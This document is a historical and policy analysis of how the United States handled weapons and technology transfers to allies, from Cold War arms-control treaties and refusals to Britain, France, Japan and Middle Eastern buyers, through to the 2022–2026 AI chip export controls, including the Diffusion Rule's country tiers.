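A missile defence can threaten a rival even though it only shoots down incoming weapons. If one superpower could stop most of the other's missiles, it might be tempted to strike first and rely on its defences to stop the weakened retaliation. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed not to build nationwide defences. The treaty originally allowed each side two sites with 100 launchers each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

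A hundred interceptors made little difference against thousands of warheads. More launchers and radars on allied territory could have changed that, especially as a site in Europe or Japan might track missiles soon after launch. In Article IX of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to transfer ABM systems or their components to other states and not to deploy them outside their own territory. The ban on deployment abroad meant that neither side could put a system it still owned on an ally's soil.

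An agreed statement initialled the day the treaty was signed extended the ban to know-how. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) reproduces it as Statement G. It barred both sides from giving other states technical descriptions or blueprints "specially worked out" for building the systems the treaty limited. They could still share general knowledge about radar or rocketry, which an ally could use.

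The United States accepted a ban on transferring missile defences but did not want the same rule for missiles and bombers. On 18 April 1972, five weeks before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was signed, its delegation stated that Article IX set no precedent for a treaty on offensive arms. It called the transfer of such arms "a far more complex issue, which may require a different solution". The obvious complication was Britain, whose submarines carried Polaris missiles bought from the United States. No ally had a comparable American missile defence to lose. Britain and France gained from the treaty, because their small nuclear forces would have struggled to get through a nationwide Soviet defence.

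Article IX of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty stayed in force for almost thirty years. The treaty covered only defences against strategic missiles, so the United States could still sell allies the Patriot, designed for shorter-range threats, and help Israel develop its Arrow interceptor. As these shorter-range defences improved, they became harder to distinguish from strategic ones, and American and Russian negotiators spent much of the 1990s trying to define the boundary by interceptor speed and by the speed and range of the target missiles used in tests.

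### Cruise missiles: SALT II

The disagreement the Americans had foreseen in 1972 came up in the next round of strategic arms talks, SALT II. Soviet negotiators wanted to repeat the ABM formula. A November 1975 draft in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* contains their proposal that neither side should transfer strategic offensive arms to other states or help those states develop them, in particular by supplying components, technical descriptions or blueprints. A separate Soviet article would have barred both sides from circumventing the agreement through third states. American officials planned to delete both articles and postpone the issue.

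Most of the argument concerned cruise missiles, small pilotless jets that fly low to avoid radar. According to Huisken, the new American model had flown more than 2,000 miles in tests, looked about as large as a seagull on radar, and was expected to land within 100 to 300 feet of its target. Several European governments wanted them, particularly after the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of more than 3,000 miles.

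Huisken argues that the Soviet Union, which had reason to fear American cruise missiles, worried increasingly about West Germany getting its own. He reconstructs the case the Soviet defence ministry might have made. The United States would keep custody of the nuclear warheads on cruise missiles stationed in Europe. But the missiles were becoming accurate enough to be useful with ordinary explosives, and nothing prevented West Germany from building a non-nuclear version, perhaps with American help. If West Germany later decided to build nuclear weapons, it would already have an accurate missile to carry them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not prohibit the non-nuclear version, because it does not cover missiles without nuclear warheads.

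In September 1977 the Soviet side insisted on an explicit ban on transferring strategic weapons technology to third parties. That December the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, told NATO ministers that the United States had not committed to withholding cruise missile technology from them. The following month the Soviet side also demanded that the United States keep ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles away from Soviet borders. In April 1978 Soviet negotiators tentatively dropped their demand for an explicit ban in exchange for a general promise. Huisken suggests they may have done so partly because the United States had signalled some flexibility about nuclear-armed cruise missiles in Europe.

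The promise became Article XII of the treaty that Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979. According to The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the treaty limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Each government promised not to circumvent these limits "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The article does not mention transfers, so Moscow could claim that selling cruise missiles to West Germany would circumvent the treaty, and Washington could deny it.

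European governments disliked this ambiguity. The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* reported a concern that the Soviet Union would cite the clause to block transfers of cruise missile technology. Europeans also worried about a protocol to the treaty, which barred deployment of ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres until the end of 1981. They expected Moscow to demand an extension of the ban as a condition of further talks. After the signing, the United States assured NATO that Article XII would not disturb existing patterns of co-operation with allies.

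Neither side ever really tested the SALT II article. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay considering the treaty, and the United States never ratified it, although Carter announced that the country would comply with its terms, as the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records. The protocol therefore never took effect. From 1983 NATO deployed ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe, but the United States owned and operated them, so it transferred none to its allies. The United States first agreed to sell cruise missiles of this family, without nuclear warheads, to Britain in 1995, ten years after SALT II would have expired.

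### The British exception: START I

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, included the explicit ban on offensive arms transfers that Moscow had sought since the 1970s. The treaty limited each side to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START I Treaty*. In its legally binding First Agreed Statement, the parties promised not to transfer such arms to third states, but exempted "patterns of cooperation" that already existed when they signed, which protected the one transfer that Washington refused to give up.

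According to the official American analysis, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, both sides recognised only one such pattern of co-operation, that between the United States and Britain. Washington was selling Britain the Trident II submarine missile to replace Polaris. It refused any limit on this relationship in a formal statement of December 1989 and maintained that the treaty did not cover British forces. It also told the Soviet side that it would store and prepare Britain's spare missiles at Kings Bay in Georgia and let British submarines use American test facilities.

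Moscow needed some protection against abuse of the exception. The treaty limited how many warheads each side could put on a missile in tests, and the United States might test a Trident with more than that and attribute the launch to Britain. In July 1990 the chief American negotiator assured the Soviet side that any long-range missile launched from American soil would count as American and have to obey the limits. Launches from British submarines were left to Britain. His Soviet counterpart called this satisfactory. The treaty also required each side to notify the other of any transfers under the exception.

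The exception was small enough for Moscow to accept. Britain was building four Trident submarines with 16 launch tubes each, and these 64 tubes equalled 4 per cent of the American limit of 1,600. Britain had also been a nuclear power since 1952, so the sale did not create a new one. Moscow would have found a similar sale to West Germany far harder to accept, even with the same number of missiles.

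START I also prohibited either side from basing its strategic arms abroad. Bombers could visit other countries temporarily, but a side that sent more than 30 abroad at once had to tell the other within 48 hours. As with the ABM Treaty, the ban kept each side from stationing these weapons in an ally's territory while still owning them, which a transfer ban alone would have allowed.

The transfer ban and its exception stayed in force until START I expired in December 2009, and the New START treaty of 2010 repeated them. The main disruption was the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left strategic weapons in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine without any transfer. In the 1992 Lisbon Protocol, the three countries joined START I and agreed to become non-nuclear states.

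### What made the clauses workable

The clauses worked best for objects that a rival could count. Battleships took years to build in yards that foreign attachés could watch, and the Washington parties exchanged keel dates and dimensions to make checking easier. Under the rules in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, a sealed missile canister counted as containing a missile once it left the plant, unless it held a training model or was on display. Inspectors therefore did not have to open each one.

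Cruise missiles were much harder to count. In the preface to Huisken's study, the series editor, Robert O'Neill, notes that nobody could reliably tell a cruise missile's range or type of warhead from its appearance, its test flights or the vehicle that carried it. The missile also fitted into an ordinary torpedo tube. Huisken adds that Soviet planners could not rule out an American attack submarine carrying more than 20, even though the published plan was for two or three. An explicit ban on transfers would have been just as hard to check, which would have made a vague clause easier for both sides to accept.

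Blueprints are even harder to track, yet the superpowers banned their transfer in the ABM Treaty. They could accept this ban because an ally that received the drawings would still have had to build large radars and launchers, which satellites could see. A similar promise about AI model weights would lack this safeguard, since a recipient could run a copied model in an ordinary data centre.

The number of suppliers mattered as well. The five Washington powers owned most of the yards that could build battleships, and the peace treaty of 1919 limited Germany, the main possible outsider, to ships of 10,000 tons. In 1972 only the two superpowers had built, or were building, defences against long-range missiles. The Non-Proliferation Treaty covered suppliers less fully, because France and China, which both supplied sensitive nuclear help, stayed outside it for more than two decades. In the suppliers'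 game, outside suppliers like these make restraint unattractive.

Both parties also had to value the underlying limit more than the sales they gave up. The United States stopped valuing the limit on missile defence that highly once it began to worry about attacks from smaller states such as North Korea and Iran. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and the promise not to arm or equip allies lapsed with it in June 2002. In 2008 the United States and Poland agreed to place ten long-range interceptors on Polish soil, which Article IX would have forbidden. The United States cancelled that plan in 2009, after strong Russian objections, and put shorter-range interceptors in Romania instead.

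## What happened when a leader refused its friends on its own?

The United States stopped sharing nuclear secrets with Britain in 1946 because of a law that Congress could change, not a promise to Moscow. It later refused to sell large computers to France, F-22 fighters to Japan and armed drones to several Middle Eastern governments, again without a treaty with a rival. It eventually relented in every case except the F-22, which it was still refusing to export when production ended.

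### Britain and the bomb

British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs, and in 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed that the two countries would keep collaborating after the war. Few members of Congress knew of this when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act. The act made it a crime, punishable by death in the gravest cases, to pass restricted atomic information to any other country, including Britain. Congress wanted to protect the American monopoly on atomic weapons. The exposure early that year of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which included a British physicist, had strengthened the case for secrecy.

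On 8 January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb. *What's the Context* (2022), a British government history blog, quotes a former atomic official who recalled in a 1982 broadcast that the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, wanted one "whatever it costs", with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". The McMahon Act does not fully explain the decision, because Clement Attlee's government had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, before the law existed. The government would probably have wanted a bomb anyway, but the law meant that Britain had to build it alone.

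Britain tested its first atomic bomb off north-western Australia on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months after ministers decided to build it. According to the UK Defence Journal, the programme took up about 11 per cent of the Ministry of Supply's budget between 1946 and 1952, while food was still rationed.

Britain also made concessions in return for limited technical information. In January 1948 it gave up its wartime right to veto American use of the bomb and let the United States take the Belgian Congo's uranium ore for two years. Talks on a fuller exchange collapsed in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs had passed on his most important secrets while working in the United States during the war, before the McMahon Act took effect.

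Britain's 1952 atomic test did not win back American help. One congressman, asked about exchanging atomic information with Britain, replied, "We would be trading a horse for a rabbit." The United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen bomb four weeks after the British test. According to a UK Government factsheet, the British Cabinet committed to a hydrogen bomb in 1954, and Britain carried out its first successful tests in the Pacific in 1957 and 1958.

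The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 gave Washington another reason to want capable allies. In July 1958 Congress changed the law to let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain met that test. The two governments signed their Mutual Defence Agreement the same month, almost twelve years after the McMahon Act.

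The 1958 condition rewarded the one ally that had built a bomb despite the refusal, and any other ally could conclude that it had to build a bomb to get help with one. The change also made Britain dependent on the United States, which the refusal had never done. Britain adopted American warhead designs, cancelled its own Blue Streak missile in 1960 and agreed in 1962 to buy Polaris submarine missiles from the United States.

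### France and the large computers

France already had the bomb, and President Charles de Gaulle wanted to keep its nuclear force under French command. Washington wanted any allied force to follow NATO's plans. According to Mounier-Kuhn's seminar slides on the history of computing, *Les supercalculateurs* (2013), the United States had refused France a missile guidance system in 1958 and 1959. In April 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, set out the policy in a secret directive, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964). He ordered controls on any equipment, technology or information likely to help a French warhead or missile programme by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs". The order also ruled out anything that would make the United States look like a major supplier. Officials were to leave other co-operation alone as far as they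 could.

The order required officials to judge how much each sale would matter. Around the same time, they had to decide on two computer sales and a French request for 63 kilograms of enriched uranium under a 1959 agreement. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk urged approval of the uranium. Refusing would cause France "only minor technical inconvenience", he wrote, but would look like breaking a promise. He was undecided about the computers. No agreement covered them, so he asked whether refusal would slow the French enough to justify blocking private trade.

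France most wanted the Control Data 6600, a computer announced in 1964 and then the fastest in the world. Designers of nuclear weapons use computers to simulate explosions they cannot easily test. Washington refused to license the 6600 for export to the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which ran both civil and military research. Mounier-Kuhn dates the refusal to May 1965, though other accounts put it in May 1966.

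In July 1966 the French government approved the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry. The embargo was one of several causes. The American company General Electric had taken control of Bull, France's main computer maker, in 1964, and French officials were already studying the industry's weakness in 1965. Under the plan, the government merged smaller French firms into a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII).

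The Plan Calcul never produced a rival to the 6600. Mounier-Kuhn writes that the plan concentrated on medium-sized business computers and left the proposed large machine, the P4, "very vague". According to Kuo (2022), in *Plan Calcul*, the government had hoped for a self-sustaining commercial industry but ended up as the programme's funder, entrepreneur and customer. In 1975 the government arranged a merger between CII and Honeywell-Bull, in which the American company Honeywell had a large stake.

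The embargo had already narrowed in October 1966, when the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the American treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, agreed that the CEA's civil side could buy large American computers but its weapons division could not. A year later the civil side had a 6600. By 1969, Mounier-Kuhn reports, France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country except the United States. Washington probably could not have known what every one of them was calculating.

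France took eight and a half years to get from its first atomic test to its first thermonuclear test, in August 1968. Britain had taken under five years and China under three. Pierre Billaud, who directed France's weapons-design centre at Limeil from 1962 to 1966, blames the delay mainly on the French government rather than on the refusal. For years the defence ministry would not fund hydrogen-bomb research, and de Gaulle became impatient only when he realised that China might build a hydrogen bomb first.

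Billaud also recalls that Limeil already had powerful American computers, including an IBM Stretch, which had been the world's fastest machine until the 6600, roughly three times as fast, replaced it. In 1965 the head of the fusion group wanted all the centre's computing power for a new simulation program. Billaud thought the obstacle was conceptual, since nobody yet understood how to compress the fuel strongly before heating it, and he removed the man from his post. The solution came in 1967, with the help of a tip from a foreign source. Billaud had reason to defend his decision, but China's faster progress without access to American supercomputers supports his view that computing power was not the main problem.

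Washington then began to help the programme it had tried to hinder. President Nixon was open to nuclear assistance for France, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, and his decisions stayed secret until 1989. In 1971 Henry Kissinger told officials to seek special assurances from France only for computers that could move more than 200 million bits a second internally (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*). In June 1975 President Ford authorised help with the design, guidance and propellants of a new generation of French missiles (*Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger*).

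The ban on computers for warhead design was still in place, but almost nobody could explain how it fitted with the rest of the policy. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, two of Kissinger's advisers, described the resulting confusion in 1975 in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. Kissinger had told the French that he would favorably consider a request for a Control Data 7600, the successor to the 6600, and they had ordered one. IBM, which the government had repeatedly told that such sales were forbidden, found out and protested. Licensing officials then balked because their only written guidance still prohibited the sale. Fowler had argued in 1966 that the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere could also forbid such sales, but Lodal and Sonnenfeldt saw little basis for that reading.

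By May 1976 Kissinger was arguing, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, that a refusal might slow the French somewhat but would not stop them. He recommended an exception to the 1964 order, partly because he hoped France would then help tighten the rules on exporting nuclear plants. France had become an important supplier of sensitive nuclear technology, and Washington needed its restraint after showing it little generosity. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had doubted that one computer would secure much restraint. Ford did not mark a decision on the memorandum.

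### Japan and the F-22

The F-22, built by Lockheed Martin, is a stealth fighter, hard to detect on radar, that can cruise faster than sound. In 1997 Congress barred the government from using money in the annual defence spending law to approve F-22 sales to any foreign government. Representative David Obey proposed the ban, and Congress kept renewing it. Supporters wanted to protect the American lead and feared that a buyer would let the stealth technology leak. The ban applied even to allies such as Britain and Japan.

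Japan needed to replace its F-4 Phantoms, which dated from the 1970s, and by 2007 it was pressing Washington for detailed information on the F-22. That summer, Congress kept its ban on exporting the plane. Japanese police were then investigating how secret data on the American Aegis naval combat system had spread within Japan's navy, and the investigation hurt Japan's chances. Japan put off buying a different fighter, hoping that Congress would relent.

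In 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, decided to stop production of the F-22 at 187 aircraft. Foreign orders might have kept the factory open, but an export version would have needed expensive changes to protect its secrets. The chairman of the Senate's appropriations committee, Daniel Inouye, suggested to Japan a price of about $250 million per aircraft. Congress allowed the Pentagon to study an export version but kept the export ban. The last F-22 left the assembly line on 13 December 2011. A week later Japan announced that it would buy 42 F-35s, a newer American stealth fighter designed from the start for export.

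Japan formed its first squadron of stealth fighters, F-35s, in 2019, twelve years after its serious attempts to get the F-22. It retired its last Phantoms in 2021. The ban did not cause all of the delay. Japan chose to wait, the F-35 ran late, and an export F-22 would also have taken years to develop.

Japan also spent about 39 billion yen on a small stealth demonstrator, the X-2, which flew in 2016. It was a research aircraft and no substitute for an F-22, but it gave Japanese engineers experience with stealth shapes and engines. When Japan began planning a successor to its F-2 fighter, it turned down a Lockheed proposal based on the F-22 and the F-35. In December 2022 it joined Britain and Italy to develop a new fighter for 2035. Japanese officials wanted the freedom to modify the aircraft themselves, which American suppliers had often restricted. The F-22 ban was at most one reason for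 this choice, because Japan would have needed to replace the F-2 anyway and had quarrelled with the United States over the F-2's software long before the ban.

Japan did not loosen its ties with the United States in the meantime. In 2018 it raised its planned F-35 fleet to 147, becoming the jet's largest foreign customer. The main loss to the United States was the option of building more F-22s. In 2017 the US Air Force estimated that 194 more would cost about $50 billion.

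The ban seems to have worked as its supporters wanted, since no F-22 technology leaked through a foreign buyer. But it could not stop other leaks, and in 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers who stole data on American military aircraft, including the F-22, from contractors in the United States.

### Middle Eastern buyers and armed drones

In 1987 seven industrial powers set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Members agree on a "strong presumption" against exporting the largest systems, known as Category I, which can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The category includes drones, since a pilotless aircraft of that size could deliver a warhead. The American MQ-9 Reaper, which can carry about 1,700 kilograms, is a Category I system.

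The presumption is not legally binding, and each member decides for itself when to make an exception. The United States sold armed Reapers to Britain but was far stricter with its Middle Eastern partners, partly because it worried about how they would use the weapons and partly to protect Israel's military advantage. In 2013 it offered the United Arab Emirates only an unarmed version of the smaller Predator, and in 2014 it turned down Jordan's request for Predators.

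China applied to join the regime in 2004 but was not admitted. It sold armed drones, most of them smaller than the Reaper, to the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Egypt and Jordan. Iraq was displaying its Chinese CH-4s by late 2015, and Jordan bought the same model within about two years of the American refusal. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China delivered about 282 combat drones to 17 countries in the decade to 2022, while the United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France. In the suppliers' game, China could meet most of the demand that Washington refused, so American restraint achieved very little.

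The replacements were cheaper but often worse. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that maintenance problems had left only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s fully fit to fly. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale the same year. Buyers that switched suppliers therefore avoided years of waiting but often got less reliable drones.

The switch also removed American influence over how the weapons were used. In January 2020 a Chinese-made Wing Loong II drone fired a missile that killed 26 cadets at a military academy in Tripoli, and a BBC investigation concluded that the Emirates had operated the drone. The United States would have attached conditions to the use of its own drones, but selling them might also have made it a party to the strike.

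Turkey, a NATO ally, asked for armed American drones, but Congress resisted. Turkish firms developed their own, and the Bayraktar TB2 first hit a target with a guided weapon in 2015. It still depended on foreign parts, and when Canada suspended exports of the drone's targeting cameras in 2020, Turkey turned to a domestic replacement. Turkey has sold the TB2 to dozens of countries, and in 2023 Saudi Arabia agreed to buy the larger Akinci. Turkey belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, but it interprets the regime's presumption against exporting large drones more loosely than Washington had.

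The United States then relaxed its rules in stages. In 2018 the first Trump administration let manufacturers sell armed drones directly to foreign governments, and in July 2020 it decided to treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as falling outside Category I. That November it proposed to sell the Emirates up to 18 of a newer Reaper model for about $3 billion, in a package with F-35s. The Emirates suspended talks on the package a year later, unhappy with American conditions. In September 2025 the State Department said it would start reviewing sales of large drones like sales of crewed aircraft instead of missiles. Saudi Arabia had reportedly asked for more than 100 Reapers.

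Officials argued that the old policy had given the market to China, which is largely true of the Middle East. Loosening the policy came too late to undo that, because the region's armed forces had already trained on Chinese and Turkish aircraft and learned that they could do without American permission.

### Delay, home-grown rivals and other suppliers

A refusal can delay the friend, push it to build its own version, or send it to someone else. The four cases produced different mixtures:

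| Refused | Delay | Home-grown product | Other supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain:** nuclear weapon secrets | Almost six years from decision to first test | Atomic and hydrogen bombs | None available |
| **France:** large computers for weapons work | Probably small | Medium-sized computers, no equivalent to the 6600 | American computers for civil use |
| **Japan:** F-22 | Up to twelve years, with other causes | Research aircraft, then a joint fighter due in 2035 | None; bought the American F-35 |
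| **Middle Eastern states:** armed drones | About two years for Jordan | None comparable; Turkey built its own after a similar refusal | China, later Turkey |

The delay was longest where nobody else could sell the same thing. In 1947 only the United States had the bomb, and in 2007 only the United States had a stealth fighter in service. Where China was ready to sell, the delay was short. France had no real substitute supplier either, but the machine it was refused mattered less than Washington supposed, and France could do much of the work on American computers it already owned.

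Building at home was the slowest and most expensive response, and only states with large industries attempted it. It rarely made them fully independent. Britain went back to American designs as soon as it could, and the French computer company merged with a partly American one. In both cases, Washington recovered influence by offering something better than what its friend had built. This has been harder in the drone market, where its friends' second choice was to buy from a rival that had its own reasons to keep them as customers.

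These four cases cannot show how often refusals work. They are well known because the refused states responded in striking ways, while governments that gave up after a refusal left little for historians to study. Egypt, whose requests for nuclear help in the 1960s failed, is a rare example. The cases also cannot show what would have happened if Washington had agreed. Britain might have tested a bomb two years earlier with American help, and an Emirati Reaper might have struck Tripoli. Three of the four cases also involve only one refused country, so the country's wealth, its politics and the technology all vary at once.

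### Research on denial and sanctions

Studies of nuclear proliferation cover more countries and deal with part of this problem. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions on countries with nuclear programmes usually fail because governments that fear sanctions never start a programme, and so are not counted. In the 1970s Congress passed laws that threatened to cut off aid to states that traded in the most sensitive nuclear technology. Miller finds that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue the bomb afterwards. Those that went ahead mostly had little American trade or protection to lose.

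Miller's finding concerns threats, but in the four refusals Washington withheld an item from Britain, France or Japan without threatening to abandon them if they built their own. Gene Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that the United States kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons by threatening to withdraw the military protection it depended on. The threat worked because West Germany faced Soviet forces across its border and had no other protector. France was farther from the front, and by the mid-1960s it had a small nuclear force of its own.

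Washington made a similar threat to South Korea, which had arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. In 1975 American officials warned Seoul that the purchase would endanger the security relationship, and South Korea cancelled it early in 1976. Refusing to sell an American plant would not have stopped South Korea, since France was willing to supply one. Alexander Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018) is more sceptical about such pressure, arguing that an alliance does much more to keep a state from starting a nuclear programme than to stop one that has begun.

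Denial alone is least effective when the technology is old or simple. R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) examines how twenty countries developed gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He argues that even developing countries can now build basic centrifuges with their own engineers, so supply controls cannot be the main barrier to nuclear weapons.

The missile regime's rules failed to keep armed drones out of the Middle East, but they worked better where its members controlled the supply. In the 1980s Argentina, Egypt and Iraq worked together on a ballistic missile, the Condor II, with the help of West German and Italian companies. West Germany and Italy belonged to the regime, and as they tightened their controls the project lost its suppliers. Argentina cancelled its part in 1991, under heavy American pressure.

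Threats can also fail against dependent allies. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, which Washington feared would collect data on the aircraft. Turkey kept the Russian system and continued developing its own fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in February 2024 with American-designed engines.

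## How do US chip controls treat allies and client states?

BIS aimed its first advanced-chip controls, in October 2022, at China and Macau. Companies in allied countries could still buy the same chips freely. Chinese firms soon began obtaining the chips, or renting time on them, through other countries, and BIS has rewritten its rules several times to close those routes. Each time, officials have had to decide which friendly states they trust to keep advanced chips away from China, and their decisions have often had little to do with which states are formal allies.

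### From China to the Gulf

The October 2022 rule put the most powerful chips, and computers containing them, on the Commerce Control List. According to Converge Digest's *Summary of new US multilateral controls*, the rule also required licences for items bound for supercomputers or chip factories in China and extended American authority over more chips made abroad. A chip was controlled only if it was fast both at computing and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its data-centre chips with slower connections, which it could sell to China without a licence.

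In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection-speed test with the performance-density test, which catches small chips that buyers could combine in large numbers. BIS had also seen Chinese firms using third countries to divert or gain access to restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), so it extended the licence requirement to some forty countries. These included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and six states that Washington classes as major non-NATO allies: Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Pakistan and Qatar. That status makes it easier to buy American arms but does not commit the United States to defend them.

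For these countries the licence was meant as a check. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS would presume approval unless the buyer was based in an embargoed country or Macau, or had a parent company there. Decisions could still be slow, and in 2024 officials reportedly held up large Gulf orders while they reviewed the security risks.

### The Diffusion Rule and its three tiers

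In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a much broader scheme, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country and, for the first time, to export the weights of the most capable closed models. It then exempted some buyers and limited how much others could buy, depending on their country.

| Tier | Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
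|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 18, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, France and Germany | No licence and no cap |
| Middle | About 150, including Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Mexico and Ukraine | Licences presumed granted, up to a national cap |
| Embargoed | China, Russia, Iran and others | Almost complete ban |

The exempt list did not match America's alliances. Ireland is neutral, and the United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan after recognising Beijing. Both were exempt, but only 12 of America's 31 NATO allies were. The other 19, including Poland, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states, were in the middle tier with countries that had no security ties to the United States. Most of the exempt places were rich and had strong export controls of their own. Several were also essential to making chips. Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and the Netherlands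 builds the machines that print them.

The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027. In H100s, the cap came to

790,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 49,400 chips,

which press reports rounded to 50,000. Because BIS set the cap in TPP, a country that bought newer chips with twice the TPP would have got half as many. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap, according to a lawyer quoted in Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?*

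Small orders did not count toward the national cap. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,680 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). This spared universities and hospitals, but thirty buyers ordering up to the limit could have brought in as many chips in one year as the cap allowed in three. BIS would have had to make sure that the thirty were really separate.

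Companies could also earn trusted status, which let them build large data centres that did not count towards the national caps. A firm from a middle-tier country could get permission for up to 320,000 chips over two years, more than six times the cap for its whole country. The big American cloud companies could build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, but they had to keep at least half their advanced computing power in the United States and at least 75 per cent in the United States and the exempt countries combined. They could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

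An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as Malaysia. These limits meant that most of the world's largest clusters, those suited to training frontier models, would be in the United States or a few close partners, whoever the customers were. A middle-tier government that turned hostile or gave Chinese firms access would have only a small part of the total within its reach.

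The controls burdened governments that had done nothing to invite suspicion. They put Israel in the same tier as Egypt and Saudi Arabia, although some of the companies that sell these chips develop them in Israel, as Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions* pointed out.

### Dropping the caps

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It objected that the rule would burden American firms and do damage abroad by "downgrading" dozens of countries "to second-tier status", according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

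A press release cannot repeal a regulation, and the worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement counted as a rule, the law firm Pillsbury reported. Exporters were also unsure whether the older ban on selling top-end chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had lapsed, because the Diffusion Rule had absorbed it. BIS settled the question only on 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance that such sales still needed a licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

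Meanwhile, in July 2025, President Trump signed an order promoting exports of the "American AI technology stack". He told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for particular foreign countries. The government would give the packages it chose diplomatic support and help with federal loans and guarantees. The stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

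The largest deals were in the Gulf. During the president's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a data-centre cluster in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, starting with a first stage of one gigawatt, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Even if half the first stage's power went to cooling and other equipment, the rest could run about 700,000 H100s at 700 watts each, fourteen times the UAE's basic cap under the Diffusion Rule. In return, the UAE promised to match its investment at home with investment in American data centres. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, announced large purchases during the same trip. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42, an Abu Dhabi group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each.

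China also benefited when President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. The rule that followed in January 2026 covered chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not the newest models.

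An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The Chinese buyer must screen its own remote users. Under the text in the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, it could have sought licences to ship up to 500,000 to China, about ten times what the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let Poland import over three years.

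### Special terms for the United Arab Emirates

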